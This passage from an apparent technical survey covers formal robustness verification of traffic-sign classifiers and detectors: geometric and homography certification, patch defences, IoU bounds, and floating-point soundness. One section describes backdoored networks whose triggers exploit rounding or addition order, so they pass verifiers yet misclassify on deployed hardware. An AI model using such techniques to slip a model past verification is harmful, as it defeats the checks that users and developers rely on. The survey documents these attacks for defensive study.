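Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, runs these steps quickly on graphics processors. A best line always passes through at least one sample, so Super-DeepG tries the possible lines directly instead of solving a linear programme for each pixel. It also uses a fixed grid of intervals, whereas DeepG refines its intervals one at a time. The table shows results for 100 images per dataset, with the rotation range split into 1° pieces.

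| Images | Rotation | Correct without rotation | Certified by both | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 98% | 98% | 210.7 s | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.7 s | 7.6 s |

Super-DeepG's speedup of up to 526 times over DeepG is partly due to hardware, because it ran on a graphics card and DeepG on an older 20-core processor. On CIFAR-10, nearly nine out of ten correctly classified images were certified to keep their label under every rotation of up to 10° in either direction, even though these rotations change many pixels by far more than any ℓ∞ proof allows.

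Splitting the range into smaller pieces raised the certified share on MNIST from 86% with 6° pieces to 98% with 1° pieces. FGV, a faster method that bounds each pixel by a plain interval, needs much smaller pieces. On the same CIFAR-10 network, it certified no more than 23% even with pieces of two millionths of a degree, though it did as well as Super-DeepG on a network trained specially for FGV.

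The method also works on somewhat larger images. On a TinyImageNet network from the competition, not trained for rotations, Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5°, in under four seconds each. FGV certified 10% before it ran out of memory. Cohen and colleagues did not test traffic signs, but the input size and number of classes in GTSRB should not be an obstacle.

### Camera motion around a flat sign

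Rotating a photograph imitates a camera that rolls about its line of sight. If the camera turns to one side or moves past the sign, one edge of the sign looks larger than the other, which no rotation, shift or uniform stretch can reproduce. But because a sign is flat, an exact mapping called a homography links the two views.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use this formula to verify networks against camera motion. In its general form, the mapping is a 3 × 3 matrix:

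H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t describe how the camera turns and moves, and n and d give the direction and distance of the flat surface. The simplest case is yaw, when the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ without moving. If u and v are a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the image centre, and f is the focal length in pixels, the pixel takes its new value from the point

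u₀ = f(f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

v₀ = fv / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

in the original photograph. The denominator produces the perspective effect, because it depends on how far left or right the pixel lies. If it reached zero, the formula would break down, but in Durand and colleagues' experiments that would take a turn of at least 72°.

They then sample pixel values, fit unsound lines to them and correct the lines based on how fast the pixel value can change, much as DeepG does. They build on *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), which allows each bound to consist of several straight pieces. Two pieces fit a pixel that turns from black to white and back to grey better than one. They pass the bounds to Venus, a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. The table gives the percentage of images that Venus proved robust,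 out of 100 per dataset.

| Motion | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down) | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (sideways) | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| To the side | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Verification took 89 minutes on average for GTSRB, compared with 8 seconds for MNIST and 41 seconds for CIFAR-10. It timed out 178 times on GTSRB. If all 100 images went through all six motions, that is about 30% of the queries, so the timeouts alone don't explain the zeros.

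The zeros are still weak evidence that camera motion fools sign classifiers in general. The networks came from the competition, so they were presumably the binarised classifiers, which are fragile even to changes of a few camera levels. A proof can also fail when no camera position changes the label. For each angle, the bounds give every pixel a narrow band of possible values, and Venus lets each pixel take any value in its band, so a counterexample may be a picture that no camera position would produce.

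The geometry of the test also differs from a car's. A limit of 72° implies a focal length of about 74 pixels for an image 48 pixels wide. A yaw of 5° then shifts the centre of the picture by 6.5 pixels and exposes a strip at the edge that has no image data. Durand and colleagues filled this strip with black, and found that mirroring the picture instead did not change the GTSRB results. In a car, the detector would crop the sign again after the camera turned, which would remove most of the shift and leave mainly the much smaller perspective distortion.

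The listed formulas for forward, sideways and vertical movement treat the flat surface as the ground, so moving the camera sideways slants the picture, as it would for an arrow painted on the road. For an upright sign facing the camera, the same general formula gives a simple shift. The method could handle that case, but the last three rows of the table may not describe it.

Smaller motions are much easier to verify. On MNIST, the share of images proved robust to yaw was 76% for turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and zero for up to 10°. Splitting the range into short pieces, as Super-DeepG does, would probably raise the figures for 5° and 10° but require more queries. Splitting may not be enough for a network with no suitable training. For a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, Durand and colleagues proved only 1% of the images robust to turns of up to 1°, and 16% to movements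 of up to 10 centimetres.

### Blur, haze and uneven light

Some effects of weather and optics are as easy to describe as brightness. Let Bx be a blurred copy of the photograph x, in which every pixel is an average of its neighbours. A mixture of the two,

(1 − t)x + t·Bx

gets blurrier as t goes from 0 to 1, and it is exactly linear in t. Next to a sharp black edge, averaging over 3 × 3 pixels can change a white pixel by a third of the full range, or 85 camera levels. A box of that radius would be hopeless to verify, but the mixture has only one uncertain number. If the nine weights of the blur can vary separately, each pixel is still a linear function of those nine weights, because the photograph is fixed.

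Researchers call robustness to coordinated pixel changes, such as those caused by camera motion, structural robustness. A few parameters can describe these changes, but most verifiers accept only an independent range for each input. A small network placed in front of the classifier therefore turns the parameters into an image. The verifier then checks the combined network over a range for each parameter, which requires no new code if the added layers are standard.

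Thin, uniform haze can also be described by a single number, the amount of haze. All parts of a sign are about equally far from the camera, so haze mixes each pixel with the same shade of grey in roughly the same proportion.

Uneven lighting takes more parameters to model. Berghoff and colleagues found GTSRB classifiers much more brittle when some parts of the image were brightened and others darkened than when brightness changed uniformly. A developer could model such lighting with four parameters, one for the brightness at each corner, and a smooth transition between them. A finer pattern of shadows would need more parameters, and splitting their ranges would soon become impractical.

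Combining transformations multiplies the number of queries too. If the ranges of rotation, scale, brightness and blur must each be split into 20 pieces, verifying all four together takes 20⁴ = 160,000 queries for one photograph. Combinations also expose more failures. Berghoff and colleagues found no failure on 94.7% of images for shifts and 93.0% for changes of scale, but on only 85.5% for the two together.

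### Masking out a patch

A sticker can have any pattern of colours, so a few parameters can't describe every possibility. Certified patch defences instead ensure that some views of the image don't contain the sticker.

Derandomised smoothing does this by voting. A classifier labels the image from one narrow band at a time, with everything else removed, and each label counts as one vote. With bands four pixels wide that wrap around at the edge, a 48 × 48 image has 48 bands. A patch eight pixels wide can touch at most 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 of them. At worst it moves 11 votes from the right class to one rival, so the label is safe if the right class leads by more than 22 votes. Unlike the random noise in the previous section, this method involves no sampling, so its guarantee has no chance of error. But the classifier has to recognise a sign from a band four pixels wide, which may be too little to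 tell two speed limits apart.

PatchCleanser classifies the image several times, each time with a different mask that leaves most of the image visible. For a patch of up to 8 × 8 pixels, nine 21 × 21 masks are enough to ensure that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

1. If all nine labels agree, the program returns that label.
2. If some masks give a label different from the majority's, the program takes each of these in turn and adds every mask as a second one. If all the resulting labels agree with the first mask's label, it returns that label.
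3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The guarantee holds for any image that the network labels correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, which takes 45 classifications to check. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch. The mask that covers the patch gives the right label, both alone and with any second mask, so it passes the test in step 2 if it is in the minority. A mask that gives a wrong label always fails that test, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label. The program therefore always returns the right label.

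As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee covers the whole procedure, not the network alone. It also depends on the patch's size. Each mask in this example hides 19% of the image. A larger patch needs larger masks, which soon hide the features that distinguish one sign from another. Eykholt and colleagues' attack used several separate stickers, which one mask might not cover. Several of the attacks on cars used posters that replaced the entire face of the sign, and a mask that covers such a poster hides the whole sign face.

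*ObjectSeeker* (2022) uses masking to protect detectors from an attacker who uses a patch to make an object disappear. It runs the detector on many masked copies of the scene, collects all the boxes, and removes duplicates. The sign stays in the results if the detector finds it in at least one copy where the mask hides the patch. One variant also guarantees that the box remains accurate, provided the patch is far from the object. Accepting boxes from many copies increases the risk of false detections.

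### Keeping the detector's box in place

All the proofs for classifiers assume the sign was cropped correctly. Researchers check a detector's box by measuring its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 means the boxes match exactly.

A verifier can bound the edges of the predicted box, but deriving a tight bound on the IoU from them is harder. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 along a line, and the predicted box starts at 0 and ends somewhere between 8 and 12. The IoU is lowest when the predicted box ends at 8, which gives 0.8. A verifier that bounds the shared length and the total length separately divides the smallest shared length, 8, by the largest total length, 12, and gets 0.67. If the requirement is an IoU of at least 0.7, this verifier fails to prove it even though it holds.

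*VerifIoU* (2024) compares these two approaches on a runway detector, and the version with exact limits on the IoU did better overall. The study handled only one box per image and left YOLO networks for later work. In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) address robustness verification for anchor-based detectors, which include many versions of YOLO. These detectors start from preset boxes, called anchors, and predict how to move and resize each one. YOLO detectors usually calculate the new size with an exponential, so the verifier has to bound another curved function between the network's output and the IoU.

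Detectors also remove duplicate boxes through non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others that overlap it heavily. A small change in one score can therefore change which box is kept. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) include this step in a check that objects don't disappear. They estimate the range of the detector's outputs under a distribution of image changes, then formally verify the suppression step within that range. The guarantee is statistical, so, like conformal verification, it may not cover the changes an attacker would choose.

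Neither approach yet gives a complete proof from road scene to label. Such a proof would have to show that the classifier correctly labels every crop the detector might produce. The proofs for the sign detector in the competition's CCTSDB-YOLO benchmark fall far short because they allowed only two inputs to vary.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates don't yet make a system secure and may even harm security. Besides the problem that wrong labels can be certified too, they point out that an attacker who sees a certificate learns how far away the nearest change of label must be, and so can skip all smaller changes. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that the word "guarantee" may lead buyers to drop other safeguards, so that certification becomes security theatre.

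Cullen and colleagues discuss the replies that a partial guarantee is still better than none and that this research is meant for specialists, who know its limits. They answer that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit, and that people without technical knowledge will eventually rely on these claims. Apart from a comparison with privacy guarantees, they offer little evidence for this prediction about how people behave.

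Their argument about attackers is not very persuasive for traffic signs. An attacker who has the network can run a verifier without anyone's help, and one who uses stickers learns nothing useful from an ℓ∞ radius. Their point about wrong labels does not affect proofs on a labelled test set, and a developer can use those proofs to compare two networks before release.

The limited scope of the guarantees is the more serious problem. None of the attacks on the four commercial cars would have fallen within an ℓ∞ box of two camera levels, so a sign classifier with a proof at that radius for every test image could be just as vulnerable to those stickers as one with no proofs.

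The specification can also be too strict. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found at a radius of 0.03, about eight camera levels. By their manual count, a person would accept the new label in 79 of the 695 counterexamples for one MNIST network and 35 of the 615 for one CIFAR-10 network, because the altered image looks like the new class. The share is probably lower for clear photographs of signs, whose designs are meant to be distinct, but a speed limit in a crop 15 pixels wide may be ambiguous before anyone alters it.

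### Changes without a proof method

Proof methods exist for changes that a short formula can describe, and for single patches of limited size. Durand and colleagues class snow and lens flare as more complex than camera motion. No accepted formula with only a few parameters describes every pattern of snowflakes on a sign, raindrops on a lens or headlight glare at night. Durand and colleagues mention a 2023 method that represents complex changes with a few hidden variables and verifies the network over their values. Such a proof covers only the images those variables can produce, and it is hard to show that these include every real snowfall.

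The homography formula applies only when the sign is flat, the camera's lens distortion is known, and nothing stands between the camera and the sign. It fails if the sign is bent, or if a branch in front of the sign shifts relative to it as the car moves. Certificates based on smoothing can handle camera motion in scenes that aren't flat, but they need a three-dimensional map of the scene. A poster that covers the whole sign is a different problem, because the image may then contain nothing that reveals the true label.

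## Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier can report that an image is robust when its box contains a counterexample, even if the method is sound on paper. Rounding can push a bound above zero, or the code can contain a bug. The network in the car may also compute slightly different scores from the one the verifier analysed.

### Rounding errors

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again, and subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0 instead of 1. The same happens in the 64-bit format at 2⁵³.

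Most rounding errors are tiny, but even a tiny error can produce a false proof because a verifier accepts any lower bound above zero. If the true smallest margin is −0.00001 and rounding raises the computed bound to 0.00001, the verifier reports a proof of a false statement. The usual protection is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the interval always contains the exact value.

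The interval that a verifier computes may not contain the value that another computer gets, because the order of additions affects the rounding. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives an example with three numbers whose exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2.

| Order of addition | 64-bit result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
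| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, but a verifier that adds in the second order gets an interval that excludes 2⁵³, which is the result on a machine that adds in the first order. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images the network processes at once.

### Networks built to fool verifiers

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit numerical errors inside a verifier. They built a network with a backdoor, a hidden part that changes the network's labels when triggered. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming missed the backdoor because of numerical errors in its solver. Verifiers that use only bound propagation don't have this weakness.

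*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) used the same method to insert backdoors that are triggered by the computer running the network. The trigger is a neuron whose inputs always equal 1, so its output is the sum of its weights. With weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the sum is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. A digit classifier with this trigger labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

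A second kind of trigger detects the order of addition. In the hardest version, the weights are 512 ones followed by ω and −ω, where ω is 2⁵³ in the 64-bit format. Adding from left to right gives 512, then ω + 512, then 512, all without rounding. If the computer starts with ω instead, rounding removes every 1 it adds, and the sum is 0, which activates the backdoor. Outward rounding can't help a verifier that adds from left to right, because there is nothing to round, so its interval contains only 512.

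Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images. All ten missed the precision trigger and the hardest order trigger, including configurations of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two of the methods used in α,β-CROWN. All ten detected the easiest order trigger, and four detected one of medium difficulty. The researchers attribute those four detections to luck, since the verifiers may have used wider intervals or a different order.

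None of the eight computing environments tested activated the hardest trigger, so that failure remains theoretical. But the easiest trigger was sensitive even to batch size. In the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, the network labelled 0.11% of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

Most of these verifiers made no mathematical mistake, because they analyse the network in exact arithmetic, where the backdoor stays off. The 32-bit version of β-CROWN is an exception. The precision backdoor in its test turns on when the sum is 1, which is the sum's exact value, so its proofs were false even for the network in exact arithmetic.

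An ordinary sign classifier has no such trigger, and rounding matters mainly when its smallest margin is close to zero. The attack is a greater concern for a carmaker that buys a trained network, because the network could pass verification on a workstation and then misread signs on the car's computer. Developers often lower a network's numerical precision to make it run faster, so the two machines may well compute differently.

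### Programming errors

Troxell and colleagues found a bug in a popular open-source verifier, which they don't name. When a property involved several wrong classes, one of its routines appeared to return only the result for the last class it checked. The verifier could therefore report an image of a 30 km/h sign as robust even if an allowed change caused it to be classified as 50 km/h, as long as no allowed change produced the last class. The bug appeared only with a certain mixed-integer option switched on, and the developers have since fixed it.

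*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports more serious flaws in a certifier by Leino and colleagues that uses Lipschitz constants. Halving the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and doubling those in the next leaves the scores essentially unchanged. After Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to a digit classifier, the certifier computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small, and so a guaranteed radius that was far too large. It reported that the network was accurate and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images at an ℓ₂ radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

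The certifier also accepted, at any radius, any image whose class scores were all equal, although such an image has a margin of zero. An attacker who knows the network can search for such an image by gradient descent.

Another flaw was in the certifier's design, which used power iteration to estimate how much a layer can stretch distances. Power iteration applies the layer to a test vector repeatedly, and its estimate approaches the true maximum from below. The estimate can therefore be slightly too small, but a sound certificate requires a value at least as large as the true maximum.

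### Tests with known answers

On most benchmarks, whether a property is true remains unknown unless some tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench avoids this problem by planting counterexamples. Training also makes its networks resist attacks elsewhere in the box, so their gradients do little to help an attack find the planted inputs.

On the 60 instances in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one. Vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and PyRAT gave 21, both without errors, while NeuralSAT gave 27 correct answers and eight wrong ones. The competition's SAT ReLU instances, which encode logic formulas, also have known answers. SuperSimple got 14 of these 100 instances wrong, and CORA got one wrong. When a formula has a solution, the network meets the conditions for a counterexample only at exact points, so rounding may explain some of these errors.

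Troxell and colleagues stress-tested verifiers for the opposite mistake. They constructed 225 instances to be robust, so any reported counterexample should be false. Each verifier had 600 seconds per instance on a 32-core processor.

| Verifier | Proved | False counterexamples | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
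| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

This test can't reveal false proofs, because a program that labeled every instance robust would get a perfect score. Troxell and colleagues used a separate set of non-robust instances to find the bug described above.

Some of the 225 labels are also less certain than others. For 22 networks with polynomial activation functions, the label is based only on a numerical search from 50 random starting points that found no counterexample, which doesn't prove that none exists. For another 31 instances, a mixed-integer solver computed the critical ε, and the largest test radii were at least 99.99% of it. Several verifiers reported false counterexamples at 99.9%, which Troxell and colleagues attribute to numerical tolerances. At radii this close to the critical ε, errors in the mixed-integer solver could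 also make the label wrong.

The test includes 35 small attention models. Seventeen use softmax, and in these each patch's best-matching key leads by so much that no allowed change can alter which key matches best. A separate bound shows that the attention output can't move far enough to change the label. The other 18 use linear attention, which replaces softmax's exponentials with products of non-negative features. In these, one key gets at least ρ times as much weight as all the others together. If ρ = 9, that key has at least 90% of the weight, so the output stays close to that key's value.

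α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all 35 robust. PyRAT proved the 17 softmax models but did not support the others, and Marabou and nnenum supported neither kind. These models process at most 32 patches or words, so they test whether a verifier treats attention correctly, not whether it can handle a large transformer.

### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results together with missing counterexamples, so the totals don't show how many were false proofs. The table covers the regular track.

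| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on image shearing, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

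Only Agate's errors have a published explanation. Its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and the results support this. Agate produced no valid counterexample on any benchmark. On safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers, it gave 661 wrong answers, and the best tools found 662 false properties there. Agate probably reached the right verdict in these cases and then wrote invalid counterexamples.

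The stricter rule for counterexamples may have caused some of the other errors. Under the old tolerance, one tool could correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the box, and both could be scored as correct.

In 2026, the organisers checked each counterexample by running its input through one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a CPU. The network's output could miss its condition by up to 0.0001, but the input had no such tolerance. A counterexample that relied on this tolerance earned full points but could not prove another tool wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so a borderline counterexample may be valid on their machine and invalid on another.

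The table probably misses some false proofs, because no other tool could challenge claims such as ACT's 200 proofs for vision transformers.

### The verifier that an AI wrote

Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no incorrect result on any benchmark. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and slope optimisation with case splitting on a graphics processor. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, call the splitting method "maybe new". They worked with Claude Code for two months, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8.

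Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN. It also won SoundnessBench, despite finding six fewer counterexamples there, because α,β-CROWN was penalized for its single error. Like PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright, Vibecheck had no recorded errors. This record is a strong result for AI-written code, but it doesn't establish that Vibecheck is sound. Many of the benchmarks date from earlier years, so the developers could check new versions of the code against published results. Unfamiliar networks with hidden counterexamples would be a harder test.

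### Safer arithmetic

Outward rounding adds less overhead than the other remedies, but it still adds some because standard matrix routines on graphics processors usually round to the nearest representable number. PyRAT's developers, for example, promise floating-point soundness only on CPUs.

A verifier can also cover the network running in the car if it follows the exact precision, rounding and order of additions that the car uses. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds computed this way are sound for the deployed network. A robustness proof obtained this way is valid only for that setup, so a new chip, library or batch size may require a new proof.

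If the order of addition can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest result. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Szász has since described two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that can bound these backdoors even when the order changes, but the work was unpublished as of February 2026. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the same number of digits after the point, because its rounding error has a known limit.

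### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write down its proof for a small, separate program to check. On the example network, splitting on h₁ gave a case with h₁ ≤ 0 and the bound

m ≥ 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

The proof file would list this case, the line that replaces each ReLU, and the multipliers ½ and ½ for the conditions x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1. The checker recomputes the bound with exact fractions, applies the two conditions and gets m ≥ 0.5. It does the same for the other cases and confirms that together they cover the whole box. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or slopes, so a bug in the verifier can make the checker reject a proof but can't make it accept a false one.

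The main drawback of proofs is their length. β-CROWN needed an average of 208,000 cases per property on one small CIFAR-10 network, and about half of the cases in such a search are final cases, which the proof must include. If the proof stored one number for each of 3,000 ReLUs in every final case, it would contain more than 300 million numbers. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof would normally describe the network in exact arithmetic, so it would not rule out the backdoors that depend on the order of addition.

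### Certifiers with verified code

Tobler and colleagues instead proved their certifier's code correct in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about what a program does. The certifier works like the Lipschitz-bounded networks described earlier, but uses a separate constant for the difference between each pair of class scores. It does all calculations with exact fractions and replaces power iteration with a slower but sound algorithm.

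The certifier's method is simple because verifying a program takes about ten times as much work as writing it. It covers only ℓ₂ changes and fully connected ReLU networks, and is useful mainly for networks whose training keeps the Lipschitz constants small. A convolution can in principle be written as a fully connected layer, but the 32-filter layer on a 48 × 48 sign described earlier would need a matrix with about 510 million entries. Some floating-point problems also remain, because the certifier's analysis assumes that the network computes its scores exactly, while the network in a car uses floating-point arithmetic.
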